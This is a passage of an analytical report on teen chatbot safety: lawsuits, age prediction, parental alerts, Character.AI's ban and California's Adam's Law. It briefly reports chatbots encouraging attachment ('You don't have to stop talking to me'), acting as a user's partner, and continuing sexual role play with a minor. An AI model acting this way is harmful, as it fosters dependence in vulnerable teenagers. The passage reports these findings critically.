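
### OpenAI

OpenAI came close to acknowledging outside pressure in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), which it published on the day the Raines sued. The company said it had planned to share more about its mental-health work after its next major update, but was writing sooner because of "recent heartbreaking cases" of people who had used ChatGPT in a crisis. It promised parental controls "soon" and released them about a month later.

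Some of the work had begun before the suit. OpenAI said it had trained its models since early 2023 not to give self-harm instructions. It also said that GPT-5, released earlier in August, gave at least 25% fewer poor responses in mental-health emergencies than GPT-4o, the model Adam used. OpenAI could hardly have written such a detailed post in a few hours, so it probably had much of the material ready or knew that the suit was coming.

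OpenAI also conceded in the post that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations, and that ChatGPT might correctly refer someone to a crisis line at first but eventually give a reply that broke the company's rules. This is close to what the Raines allege happened to their son. A company that only wanted good publicity would have had reason to leave this out, so the post probably reflects some real concern as well as damage control.

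OpenAI has a legal reason not to credit the lawsuits for its safety changes. In California, plaintiffs who bring strict-liability claims can use a later safety improvement as evidence that the earlier design was defective. In a later update on its mental-health work, OpenAI described new safeguards and covered the coordinated lawsuits under a separate heading, without linking the two. Given the legal risk, that silence is weak evidence that the lawsuits didn't prompt the safeguards.

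The Raines' suit very likely led OpenAI to introduce parental controls sooner, though it is harder to say whether it would otherwise have introduced them months later or not at all. The evidence that the suit prompted age prediction is weaker, because OpenAI also needed age prediction to offer erotic content to adults, and announced it while the federal inquiry and the Senate hearing were both in the news. Axios' *OpenAI and Character.AI tighten safety after chatbot-linked suicides* concluded that October that AI companies were racing to add their own guardrails before regulators imposed some.

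That explanation fits ChatGPT for Teens better than any single lawsuit does. PYMNTS's *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors* (2026) reports that by the summer of 2026, states were adopting their own protections for minors while Congress stalled. OpenAI had an interest in showing that it already had a teen version. The parents had helped create that political pressure, but so had many other people.

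### Meta

The bereaved parents had the least to do with Meta's first changes. Reuters reported that Meta removed the passages about romantic conversations from its guidelines after Reuters journalists asked about them, before the story appeared. Hawley opened an investigation the day after publication, so neither he nor any other senator could have prompted the removal. The reporters and whoever leaked the guidelines deserve most of the credit.

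The interim rules had several possible causes. The senators' anger and the attorneys general's letter help explain the limits on romantic conversations. The attorneys general had already written to Meta about its chatbot before the leak, according to Public Citizen's *State AGs warn big tech about AI use on kids*. The new rules also covered suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. Common Sense Media had just given Meta its test results on those subjects, so it may have influenced those rules.

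Meta made its later changes as New Mexico's lawsuit against it approached trial. The state had sued in 2023, before Sewell Setzer died, and Revolving Door Project says a judge later allowed it to include chatbots in the case. The trial was close when Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters, and the company had good reason to do so before a jury heard about them.

Child-safety pressure from journalists, state officials and product testers probably caused most of Meta's changes. The evidence that bereaved parents caused them is weak. Their testimony made chatbots a bigger political issue, which made doing nothing riskier. But Meta would almost certainly have removed the passages even if no parent had sued a chatbot company, because it could not have defended them in public.

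## Do the age limits and parental controls protect children?

Some of the new protections work and others mostly don't. When testers posed as teenagers in the summer and autumn of 2026, ChatGPT refused sexual role play and usually encouraged a user in crisis to talk to an adult. But few alerts reached linked parent accounts, and testers who had registered as adults never got the teen version, even after they wrote that they were 13. It is harder to say whether teenagers have come to less harm since the changes.

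### How age prediction makes mistakes

Age prediction relies on habits that are more common among minors than adults. ChatGPT's software may consider a user's stated age, patterns of use and general topics of conversation, according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*. None of these signals is conclusive. A maths teacher may ask about eighth-grade algebra every afternoon, and a 16-year-old with a summer job may ask about tax forms at midnight.

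A company that uses age-prediction software has to decide how confident the software must be before it treats someone as a minor. If it accepts weaker evidence, it will catch more minors but also restrict more adults. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) says the company defaults to the safer settings when it is unsure, which restricts some adults in order to miss fewer teenagers.

Suppose, for illustration, that a service has 1,000,000 accounts, 10% of which belong to minors, and that its software correctly flags 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults.

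| | Treated as minors | Treated as adults | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minors | 90,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Adults | 45,000 | 855,000 | 900,000 |
| Total | 135,000 | 865,000 | 1,000,000 |

The software misses 10,000 of the 100,000 minors and flags 45,000 of the 900,000 adults. A third of the flagged accounts belong to adults, even though the software is wrong about only one adult in 20, because there are nine adults for every minor. If minors held 2% of the accounts, adults would make up 73% of those flagged. The company could also flag accounts on weaker evidence. If the software then caught 95% of the 100,000 minors but flagged 15% of the 900,000 adults, it would miss 5,000 fewer minors and restrict 90,000 more adults.

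The TechRadar article *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported after the rollout that adults wrongly placed in the teen version were complaining, partly because proving their age means giving up some privacy. A 14-year-old misclassified as an adult has no reason to complain and may not know that a teen version exists. OpenAI can therefore learn about its mistakes with adults from complaints, but to count the minors it misses, it has to test the software on people whose ages it already knows.

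Neither of OpenAI's descriptions of the system gives an error rate. The only public figure comes from a Wall Street Journal report that the software took minors for adults about 12% of the time, as summarised in Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI*. The Decoder, a technology site, applies this rate to roughly 100 million weekly users under 18, which would mean 12 million misclassified minors. The real number could be much lower, because teenagers who give their true age get the teen version without any age prediction, and it is unclear whether the 12% covers them. OpenAI may also have improved the software since. There seems to be no public figure for the share of adults it wrongly flags as minors.

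### Testers who said they were children

A test published in October 2026 gave a worse result than would be expected from the 12% figure. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), testers opened several accounts with a stated age of 19 and sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days, on subjects such as puberty, middle-school homework and needing a lift from a parent. ChatGPT moved none of the accounts to the teen version, even when testers gave their age as 13 and the chatbot's replies referred to it.

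One possible explanation is that the software depends heavily on an account's history, and a week wasn't long enough to build one. Relying on history would be a reasonable way to avoid mistaking adults for minors, but it is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's promise to use the safer settings when its information is incomplete. A parent who saw the chatbot refer to a child's age might wrongly assume that the teen protections were on.

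The academic paper *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026) found a similar gap at other companies. It reports 1,050 automated experiments on ChatGPT, Gemini, Meta AI, Copilot and Perplexity, run in December 2025 and January 2026, mostly before ChatGPT's age prediction launched. Many simulated a child aged 5 to 11. When asked to estimate the child's age, the chatbots were right 93% to 99% of the time if the child had stated an age or school year. If the child had given only hints, such as a favourite television programme, accuracy rose from 19% to 42% as the conversation went on. None of the chatbots blocked the child, although the companies' policies exclude under-13s (Google allows them with a parent's consent).

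The researchers also built a prototype that did act on a child's age, so doing this is probably not technically difficult. The federal children's privacy law may discourage companies from finding out users' ages, because a general service needs a parent's consent to collect data from a child under 13 only if it has "actual knowledge" of the child's age. The researchers accuse the companies of "willful ignorance" and want regulators to make clear that a service has this knowledge when a child states their age in a chat.

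### Whether alerts reach parents

Common Sense Media (2025) tested OpenAI's parental controls and reported in October, less than a month after their launch, that alerts about suicide or self-harm frequently arrived more than 24 hours after the conversation. It still credited OpenAI with meaningful progress and rated ChatGPT "High" risk, the second-worst rating.

The Family Online Safety Institute (FOSI), a nonprofit whose members include technology companies, ran its own test with a simulated teenage account in November 2025. Zhu, in *Testing OpenAI Parental Controls*, found weaknesses in age assurance, delays before settings took effect and exposure to risky content. Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT for Teens tackles risky chats and homework shortcuts* quotes the testers' conclusion that the protections were "optional, easy to bypass, and inconsistent in blocking harmful content." OpenAI has since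 joined FOSI.

In the October 2026 test, the Youth AI Safety Institute checked the alerts by setting up more than a dozen new accounts, each linked to a parent's account. Testers posing as teenagers disclosed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or an eating disorder in conversations that lasted from under five minutes to an hour. OpenAI aims to alert parents within an hour, but no alert arrived for any of these accounts.

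OpenAI replied that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work. Some of the test accounts had been linked for less time than that, so part of the result may reflect the waiting period. Others had been linked for longer, and Fowler (2026), writing for the institute in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, reports that failures continued well beyond three hours. Neither OpenAI nor Fowler says how many failures remain without the newest accounts. OpenAI added the waiting period to its help pages only after the test, so parents who linked accounts in a crisis before then would not have known about it.

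Alerts did arrive in a longer test that used the same accounts for weeks. Before the launch of ChatGPT for Teens, one account sent 541 messages that psychiatrists had judged serious enough to call for crisis help. The parent's account received two alerts, three hours and three days after the first such message. After the launch, a second account sent 251 such messages and produced two alerts, each within an hour of the testing on that subject. Alerts were faster after the launch, but the comparison rests on only four alerts.

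The alerts didn't include the time of the conversation, and no more came when the supposed teenager kept discussing suicide or eating disorders. These gaps are a bigger problem than the low number of alerts, since a parent doesn't need hundreds. The institute infers that the system responds to a build-up of worrying messages and gives too little weight to how serious a single message is. If so, it could miss a teenager who has used ChatGPT for homework all year and then confides in it for the first time. Four alerts are too few to establish how the system works, but OpenAI could settle the question by publishing what triggers an alert.

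Human review makes some delay inevitable. Still, the institute says that when it tested mental-health apps designed for teenagers, similar disclosures led to a call to a parent within 15 minutes. ChatGPT has far more users than those apps, so matching their speed would require many more reviewers or relying more on the software.

Teenagers can report harmful replies themselves, but that may not get a response either. In CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, researchers used an account for an invented 13-year-old in Dublin to report ChatGPT's replies through OpenAI's form for European users. They received a response to only one report.

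### What changed in ChatGPT's replies

The Youth AI Safety Institute tested ChatGPT on teenage accounts shortly before the teen version launched, so it could send the same prompts again afterwards. Psychiatrists had judged that 201 of the institute's 390 mental-health prompts called for crisis help. The table shows how often ChatGPT's replies to those 201 prompts included each kind of help.

| Kind of help | Before launch | After launch |
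|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referral to a specific medical or mental-health professional | 68% | 58% |
| Any hotline, professional or general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The fall from 77% to 74% amounts to about six prompts and could easily be chance. Hotline referrals fell more overall, but not on every topic. They dropped from 63% of replies to 3% on depression and from 88% to 77% on suicide and self-harm, but rose from 4% to 58% on substance use. The institute acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the results can't show that the teen settings caused the decline. ChatGPT fell short of the institute's 95% standard both before and after the launch.

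Clinicians judged much of the advice sound, and ChatGPT generally did not supply dangerous information. But its replies became harder to read, rising from roughly an eighth-grade level to a tenth-grade one, although they were about half as long. Almost all the earlier replies to serious prompts contained a question, often to check whether the teenager was in immediate danger, but only 13% of the later ones did. OpenAI may have been responding to a 2025 complaint from Common Sense Media that ChatGPT kept conversations going by ending its replies with questions. If so, the company removed useful safety checks along with the questions that kept users chatting.

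The new version did little to discourage attachment to the chatbot. The testers sent 168 prompts about friendship, feelings and growing up, and the replies were mostly the same as before the launch. When a tester wrote that friends were worried about how much they talked to ChatGPT, it still answered, "You don't have to stop talking to me." It refused direct requests for romantic or sexual role play, but in less explicit exchanges it sometimes answered as if it were the user's partner. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* points out that teenagers can also set the chatbot's tone to be warmer and more enthusiastic.

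Testers easily got round both the hours a parent can set for Study Mode and the hours when a parent can block ChatGPT altogether. With Study Mode off, ChatGPT completed the assignment in all 80 attempts, usually after showing a reminder about Study Mode. Testers saw only two reminders to take a break in nearly 2,000 prompts.

Based on these results, the institute rated ChatGPT "Unacceptable" for under-18s and asked OpenAI to keep teenagers off it until independent tests show that the protections work. The evidence supports the criticism of the alerts better than it supports a ban. A chatbot that usually urges a distressed teenager to find an adult may be better than whatever the teenager would use instead, and the test could not compare the two.

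### How many families use the controls

OpenAI does not appear to have published how many families have linked accounts. According to notes by Better Internet for Kids (2026), the company reported "good engagement from families" at a briefing for European child-safety organisations and said it wanted to reach more parents, but it gave no figure.

Take-up of parental controls is probably low. Spark & Stitch Institute's *ChatGPT’s New Parental Controls* cites a FOSI survey in which almost half of parents were not using the controls already available on other digital media. Take-up may be even lower for ChatGPT's controls because the teenager must also agree to them, and a teenager who is hiding a crisis may be among the least likely to agree.

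Low take-up limits what better alerts can achieve. Suppose that 30% of teenagers in crisis have linked accounts and that a prompt alert goes out for half of those. Only 15% of parents would hear in time, and even a perfect alert system would reach only 30%. The other 70% of teenagers would depend on how ChatGPT itself responds, so the default protections matter more than the optional ones.

Parents seem to want alerts. For *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots*, Driscoll, Vucharatavintara and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 parents of children aged 6 to 18 about 12 invented exchanges. In one, a child asks whether to climb onto the roof for a better view of the stars. Most parents wanted a real-time message, such as a text, when their child raised a sensitive subject. They also wanted the chatbot to ask what a child meant when a question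 was ambiguous, explain why it was refusing a request, suit its language to the child's age and refer the child to a person when necessary.

Existing controls are much cruder than this and mostly switch whole features on or off. The October 2026 test detected no difference between accounts registered to 13-year-olds and to 17-year-olds. Twenty-four parents can't represent parents in general, and people often ask for more detailed settings than they would use. A chatbot that adjusted to a child's age and asked sensible questions by default would give parents some of what they want without making them configure anything.

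### After Character.AI closed open-ended chat

Character.AI's ban went much further than any parental control, and some teenagers took it badly. Jones reports in *Teens are upset that they can’t speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore* that the company gave some of its heaviest young users several extra weeks, with chats limited to an hour, to soften the change. He also cites estimates from the analytics company Similarweb that suggest how attached the site's users were. In the months before the ban, the average American visitor came 26 times a month for 18 minutes each time, or nearly eight hours in all, compared with 13 visits of six minutes, or 78 minutes, for ChatGPT. The estimates don't separate out under-18s, so they can't show how many left or what they did next.

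The fullest accounts of how young users feel about such limits come from Reddit. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, September 2026) analysed 3,930 posts that software had judged likely to come from teenagers, about chatbots including Character.AI, Replika and ChatGPT. One user had relied on an app to manage their mental health and could no longer use it because they were a minor. Others accepted limits on sexual content but objected to losing emotional support and creative writing. Another left a service after it asked for a face scan.

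Many of the posts also support the case for restrictions. Users described giving up sleep, schoolwork and friends for a chatbot, and one described a character that continued a sexual role play after the user said they were underage. One user had a panic attack when a site was unavailable, which is a reason to worry both about removing a chatbot suddenly and about letting a teenager become so dependent on one.

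These posts can't show how common these experiences are. The researchers searched for signs of attachment and distress, and a teenager who stopped using Character.AI without much trouble had little reason to write about it. Software inferred the users' ages, so some may have been adults.

*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 occasions, including Character.AI's ban, when a company altered or withdrew a chatbot that people used for companionship. It compares posts in the related Reddit communities before and after each change. Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts rose immediately after a change began. The effects tended to be worse when the company removed the features that sustained the relationship or gave users little help with the transition.

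The result is a warning to any company planning a ban, but it doesn't show that Character.AI's ban made teenagers suicidal. It combines 30 events, many of which affected adults. The sample also leaves out most changes that provoked no documented backlash, unless users lost access completely, so the average probably overstates the effect of a typical change. People with a grievance may also have posted more that week, which would raise a community's measured distress even if nobody in it felt worse.

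There is little evidence about whether Character.AI's teenage users moved to other apps. Do and colleagues describe earlier research in which users of Soulmate, a companion app that shut down, often tried to recreate their companions elsewhere. Some of Character.AI's users probably did the same. If they chose Replika, which did almost as badly as Character.AI's characters in the Singapore tests, the ban may have done little for their safety. Others may have stayed on Character.AI. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of how young people use Character.AI, notes anecdotal evidence that they got past its age rules, but this evidence seems to date mainly from before the ban.

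### Measuring injuries and deaths

None of these tests and studies measured whether fewer teenagers have been injured or died since the changes. Measuring that would require linking health records, such as records of hospital visits for self-harm, to records of chatbot use.

Character.AI's ban applied to 17-year-olds but not to 18-year-olds, which makes an unusually good comparison possible. If open-ended chat had been harming users, injuries should have fallen after November 2025 among those just under 18 compared with those just over. Researchers would need the company's records of who used the service before the ban and their ages. If the company deletes the minors' data left out of its bankruptcy sale, this comparison may become impossible.

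Death counts alone would probably not show whether banning teenagers from chatbots prevents suicides. Suppose that two million teenagers lost access and that 10 in every 100,000 would normally die by suicide in a year, or 200 in total. Chance alone would typically move that total up or down by about 14, so if the ban prevented 20 deaths, the fall would be hard to distinguish from normal variation. Non-fatal self-harm is much more common, so an effect on it would be detectable sooner.

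OpenAI could already report how many teenagers have linked accounts, how many alerts it sends, how long they take to arrive and how many are false alarms. It could also test its age prediction on people of known age and publish separate error rates for 13-year-olds and 17-year-olds, since a 17-year-old is presumably harder to tell from an adult. It could release all these figures without revealing anyone's conversations.

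## Can companies steer the campaign? The California example

In California, OpenAI tried to influence the rules that child-safety pressure would produce. Over about a year, it lobbied against a child-safety bill, filed its own ballot measure, partnered with the bill's sponsor, and endorsed a law that legislators had named after Adam Raine, whose parents are suing the company.

### One bill signed and one vetoed

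Both chatbot bills that Governor Newsom considered in October 2025 had passed the Legislature a month earlier, according to Bloomberg Government's *Children Safety Restrictions on AI Chatbots Passed in California* (2025). Senator Steve Padilla's SB 243 regulated how companion chatbots behave. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1064, which Common Sense Media sponsored, would have kept children from using many of them.

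Newsom signed SB 243, which requires companies to have a protocol for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. Companies must also tell minors that they are talking to AI, remind them to take breaks and prevent sexually explicit material, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026).

Newsom vetoed AB 1064 because he feared it was too broad. Lobbyists for OpenAI and other technology companies had opposed the bill, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. Common Sense Media blamed the tech lobby in a response titled *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation*. The lobbying may have influenced Newsom, but his worry about the bill's breadth was reasonable.

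### Two ballot measures become one

Californians can put a proposed law to a public vote by collecting enough signatures, and the governor can't veto the result. Common Sense Media filed such a measure that autumn. The California Attorney General's official summary, *Child Safety Requirements for Artificial Intelligence Products* (2025), describes a ban on giving children AI products that pose an "unacceptable risk", including some companion chatbots. The measure would also have allowed new monetary penalties in lawsuits over harm to children, and banned smartphones in schools.

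OpenAI filed a rival measure in December. CalMatters (2026) reports that it largely repeated existing law, and critics called it a manipulative attempt to block stronger protections. Each measure provided that the one with more "yes" votes would prevail, so OpenAI's could have cancelled the other, which would have changed a lot. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, noted that ballot measures on technology had until recently been unusual. But in 2020 Uber, Lyft and other companies had spent $200 million on a successful measure that largely exempted them from a state employment law.

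On 9 January 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media announced a joint measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Common Sense Media says it wrote the text, though the measure was formally an amendment to OpenAI's filing. The joint version dropped the smartphone ban and the ban on minors using chatbots capable of erotic conversation. Common Sense Media's original would also have let families sue, while the joint version left enforcement of its new rules to the attorney general, according to Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* (2026).

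Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told KQED that Common Sense Media had credibility with voters, lawmakers and parents, and that trust was important for the company's "societal license to be able to operate." OpenAI had other reasons to want a trusted ally in California, where CalMatters notes it also faced proposed ballot measures on its conversion to a for-profit structure and on catastrophic risk.

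James Steyer, the founder and chief executive of Common Sense Media, said he wanted to avoid confusing voters with competing measures. He told KQED he would use whatever combination of strategies got protections into law.

Common Sense Media gave up a ban that it probably could have won only through a public vote, which would have bypassed Newsom, who had just vetoed one. But the group might have lost an expensive contest with OpenAI and ended up with nothing.

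### The joint measure and its critics

The *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* would have required chatbot companies to estimate users' ages, assess risks to children every year, offer parental controls and undergo annual independent audits. It would also have banned advertising targeted at children.

On 4 February, representatives of eight child-safety and technology-accountability groups sent legislators a list of objections. Bennett, Haworth and colleagues (2026) objected most to the measure's definition of "severe harm", which covered only significant physical injury from suicide, attempted suicide, self-harm or threats of violence. Because the required risk assessments depended on that definition, a company could have found that its chatbot posed no child-safety risk even if it left teenagers isolated and depressed. Other clauses did address eating disorders, sexual content and emotional dependence.

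The groups also objected to the limits on lawsuits. Only the attorney general could have enforced the new duties, with penalties of up to $1,000 per violation or $10,000 for wilful misconduct. Families could still have sued over violations of SB 243's older rules, and brought individual cases under other state laws, as the Raines have done. But the clause protecting those cases covered only people suing individually. Although the text did not expressly ban class actions, a company would surely have cited the clause against one.

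Some of the groups' other objections were weaker. They complained that a company would have had to alert parents only if it was certain that a child would suffer harm, but under the text "a material risk" was enough. They also thought an exemption for software used "solely for commercial use by business entities" might cover ChatGPT, which seems unlikely because millions of teenagers use it for homework.

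The Legislature would have needed a two-thirds vote in each house to change the measure later. Padilla opposed the measure partly because he thought it would become part of the state constitution. He seems to have been mistaken, since the California Attorney General's official summary, *Child Safety Requirements for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Products, Including Chatbots* (2026), calls it an initiative statute, meaning an ordinary law that voters pass. Legislators later approved a stricter chatbot law by far more than two-thirds, so the threshold might not have stopped them. The measure also required any change to further its purposes, which could have been a bigger obstacle because companies could have used that condition to challenge stricter rules in court.

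In March the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a digital-rights group, joined a coalition that asked OpenAI to withdraw the measure. In its letter, the coalition cited the lawsuits over teenagers' suicides and wrote, "A company with this record does not get to write the rules." EPIC (2026) also objected to a company writing the rules that would govern it, called the protections too narrow and criticised the limits on families' lawsuits.

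Companies help write many laws, but legislators can hold hearings on a bill and amend it. Voters can only accept or reject a ballot measure. John Bennett, who directs the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, complained that Steyer had negotiated alone with OpenAI and left out groups that had been working with Bauer-Kahan. He was also puzzled that Common Sense Media had compromised first, according to LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*. Campaigners usually file a very strong ballot measure and use it to bargain with legislators, he said.

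Common Sense Media did not directly address the groups' objections. It said the measure would be the country's strongest law on AI safety for young people, whether voters or legislators passed it.

### The coalition OpenAI paid for

OpenAI pledged $10 million to promote the measure, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI*. The campaign worked through the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition. Futurism reports that lawyers working for OpenAI founded the coalition.

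The San Francisco Standard found that OpenAI was the coalition's only funder. The coalition did not mention OpenAI on its website or in the emails it sent asking child-safety groups for support. Several groups said they had not known of the connection. One nonprofit leader told the Standard that learning of it gave them "a very grimy feeling" and called the emails "pretty misleading."

Mysterium VPN, a privacy company that summarised the Standard's findings, says two of the coalition's 14 members resigned. The coalition's emails had named some Assembly members' offices as collaborators, but those members told the Standard they had never discussed a bill with the coalition.

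OpenAI announced its support for the ballot measure itself in January. NBC Bay Area also reported that OpenAI was joining forces with the coalition, according to the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *OpenAI Joins Coalition to Help Keep Kids Safe When Using Artificial Intelligence*. But "joining" suggests that the coalition was already independent, and a small charity deciding whether to sign a statement about children might never have seen the news reports. OpenAI did not respond to Gizmodo's request for comment.

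Gizmodo also suggested that the measure might benefit an age-verification company headed by Sam Altman. There is little evidence for that motive. The measure let companies use their own age estimates or signals from a phone's operating system, and OpenAI had already built its own software.

### From the ballot to Adam's Law

On 10 February, the California Secretary of State (2026) cleared the measure for signature gathering. By March, according to Mysterium VPN, the coalition's public-relations firms were asking groups to endorse "core policy principles" instead of the ballot measure, and OpenAI then turned to the Legislature. The measure does not appear to have qualified for the November ballot.

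Padilla had meanwhile introduced SB 1119, a new chatbot bill. Business groups opposed it unless legislators amended it, but the California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026) called it "an important step in the right direction". The Chamber welcomed having the issue back in the Legislature rather than on the ballot.

Bauer-Kahan and another Assembly member, Buffy Wicks, joined Padilla as authors, and they called the bill Adam's Law. It passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4 on 31 August 2026. In the California Senate's *A Victory for Children*, Matthew and Maria Raine described it as "a serious and much needed step forward". Newsom signed it on 10 September.

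OpenAI announced its support on the day of the final vote. O'Leary (2026), in *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety*, praised the bill for combining strong protections with continued access to useful tools. Such a late endorsement can't have done much to get the bill through the Legislature, especially as the Senate had already approved an earlier version with no votes against. It may have made it easier for Newsom to sign the bill, and it let OpenAI share credit for a law it probably could no longer stop.

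### What Adam's Law requires

Most duties in the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), take effect on 1 July 2027. A company must either determine which users are under 18, mainly from an age signal sent by the phone's operating system or app store, or give everyone the main protections for children. Before it releases a new or substantially changed companion chatbot, it must assess the risks to children and take reasonable steps to reduce them. It must also publish a safety policy.

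By default, a minor can use a companion chatbot for no more than an hour at a time and two hours a day, and notifications are off. Only a parent can change these settings, and parents can block access altogether for a child under 16.

Companies must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from encouraging self-harm, expressing romantic interest in a child, claiming to be conscious, flattering a child excessively, encouraging emotional reliance or discouraging a child from confiding in an adult. Much of this list matches the complaints in the parents' lawsuits.

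If a company finds a "credible and imminent threat" of self-harm, the law requires it to either alert a parent whose account is linked or give the child a quick way to connect to a crisis helpline. CalMatters reported that companies will have to alert parents, but they can choose the helpline alone. A company must notify a parent, where practicable, if it knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, and it must keep the relevant records for at least three years. That could help a parent like Megan Garcia, who had not been allowed to read her son's final messages.

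Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. A child who suffers actual harm, or a parent acting for the child, can sue for damages, although emotional harm counts only if it amounts to serious distress. Families can still bring product-liability claims.

The law also deletes SB 243's rules for users known to be minors. California laws usually take effect on 1 January, so the old rules seem likely to end six months before the new ones begin. If so, minors will have fewer legal protections in the first half of 2027 than they had in 2026.

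### The three proposals compared

Legislators had removed several parts of AB 1064 before Newsom vetoed it, including its audits. The table marks provisions known from the original version.

| | AB 1064 | Ballot measure | Adam's Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minors' access | No companion chatbots foreseeably capable of listed harms | Allowed, with safeguards | Allowed, with safeguards |
| Harms covered | Encouraging self-harm, sexually explicit conversations and others | Mainly significant physical injury | Physical, financial and severe psychological harm; serious privacy violations; discrimination |
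| Time limits | None | Parents can set them | An hour a session and two hours a day, unless a parent changes them |
| Safety plans | Risk assessments in the original version | Annual risk assessment and a public policy | Risk assessment before a release or substantial change, and a public policy |
| Alerts to linked parents | None | By default, for a material risk of severe harm | For a credible and imminent threat, unless the company offers a helpline connection instead |
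| Independent audits | In the original version | Every year | Every two years, with the first generally due by 2029 |
| Families' right to sue | In the original version, with punitive damages | None for the new duties | Yes, for actual harm |
| Later amendment | Ordinary majority | Two-thirds, and only to further the measure's purposes | Ordinary majority |

Adam's Law is stronger than the ballot measure on most of the points critics raised, and the difference is especially clear for romantic role play. Common Sense Media said the ballot measure would prevent chatbots from simulating romantic relationships with children, but the text restricted role play only if it was sexually explicit, told a child to engage in sexual conduct or materially interfered with real relationships. Adam's Law applies to any expression of romantic interest in a child.

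The ballot measure was stricter about alerts and audits. It would have required auditors to test a chatbot's replies every year, while Adam's Law mainly has them check whether a company has suitable policies and follows them. Companies with annual revenue below $500 million don't need an audit until 2032. That delay would cover a company as small as Character.AI, even though companion apps were among the worst performers in the Singapore tests.

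Costs to the state, rather than lobbying, may explain the weaker audits. The April version of SB 1119 would have required the attorney general to write regulations and publish an annual report on the audits. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) warned that this would be costly for the state, and the final law contains neither requirement.

The ballot measure also applied more clearly to ChatGPT, because it covered most software that simulates conversation. Adam's Law covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. ChatGPT probably qualifies, and OpenAI's endorsement discusses how the law would affect it, but a company could still dispute this in court.

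### How much influence OpenAI had

Some passages of Adam's Law closely follow the ballot measure, including the definition of a child-safety policy, the duty to test safety features with samples of children and parents, and the rule against asking a child to spend money to maintain the relationship. O'Leary says the bill builds on OpenAI's work on the measure. The text OpenAI negotiated with Common Sense Media was therefore probably one of the law's starting points. Legislators then added many protections that critics had found missing, including a right to sue and recognition of psychological harm.

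OpenAI seems to have got at least part of what it wanted on memory. Companies must turn off a chatbot's memory of past conversations by default for users under 16, but with effective guardrails they can leave it on for 16- and 17-year-olds. O'Leary praised legislators for preserving "responsible uses of ChatGPT's memory feature". The plaintiffs in San Francisco list lasting memory among ChatGPT's design faults. Adam Raine was 16, so the law named after him would allow the feature by default for someone his age.

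The law may also restrict OpenAI less than its rivals. OpenAI already bars ChatGPT from engaging in romantic role play with teenagers or telling them it is conscious. The two-hour daily limit should affect few ChatGPT users, who tend to chat for much less time than users of companion apps.

OpenAI's biggest gain was that teenagers can keep using companion chatbots, partly because Newsom had already rejected AB 1064's restrictions. The January merger then removed the ban from the ballot, the one route that avoided another veto. If Common Sense Media had kept its original measure and won, California's law would have restricted teenagers' access more.

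The threat of a public vote may also have helped produce a stronger law than SB 243. It led OpenAI to negotiate, and the Chamber of Commerce's letter suggests it made some businesses more willing to accept a bill. There were other pressures, though. Even before filing its ballot measure, Common Sense Media had promised to bring back a chatbot bill in 2026, families kept suing, and almost no legislator voted against SB 1119. California would probably have passed a chatbot law that year without the ballot fight, though perhaps later or against more opposition.

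OpenAI had more success negotiating privately with one organisation than in the Legislature. The January agreement denied families a right to sue over the new duties, but legislators had restored that right by the end of August. This is only one case, but it suggests that a company can steer a campaign more easily when it can choose which campaigner to bargain with.

### Common Sense Media's independence

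Common Sense Media has partnered with OpenAI since January 2024, when the two announced they would work together on AI guidelines and educational materials for families. It has since negotiated a law with OpenAI and accepted money for its testing institute from the OpenAI Foundation, and it still rates OpenAI's products.

These ties have not made the group a reliable ally of the company. It sponsored AB 1064 while OpenAI lobbied against it. It rated ChatGPT "High" risk in October 2025, and a year later, after OpenAI had launched its teen version, the group's institute changed that to "Unacceptable", the worst possible rating. A group trying to protect its funding would hardly have rated its funder's main product so harshly. But the second rating came after Newsom had signed Adam's Law, which leaves unclear whether the group would have published it during its joint campaign with OpenAI.

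The ties are more concerning when Common Sense Media negotiates. In its announcement of the joint measure, Common Sense Media (2026) said that companion chatbots "are not safe for anyone under 18", yet the measure would have let minors use them. Steyer could reasonably defend this as a compromise that offered children some protection soon. But the other groups had not agreed to it, and a parent who trusted the organisation's reviews might not have realised that it was promoting weaker rules than its own experts recommended.

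Other researchers can check Common Sense Media's product ratings by repeating its tests, but its claims about a law it has negotiated are harder for parents to check. It called the joint measure the strongest of its kind in the country, yet a parent would have had to read 13 pages of legal text to learn how narrowly the measure defined severe harm.

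## Have child-safety lawsuits and laws produced duties on catastrophic risk?

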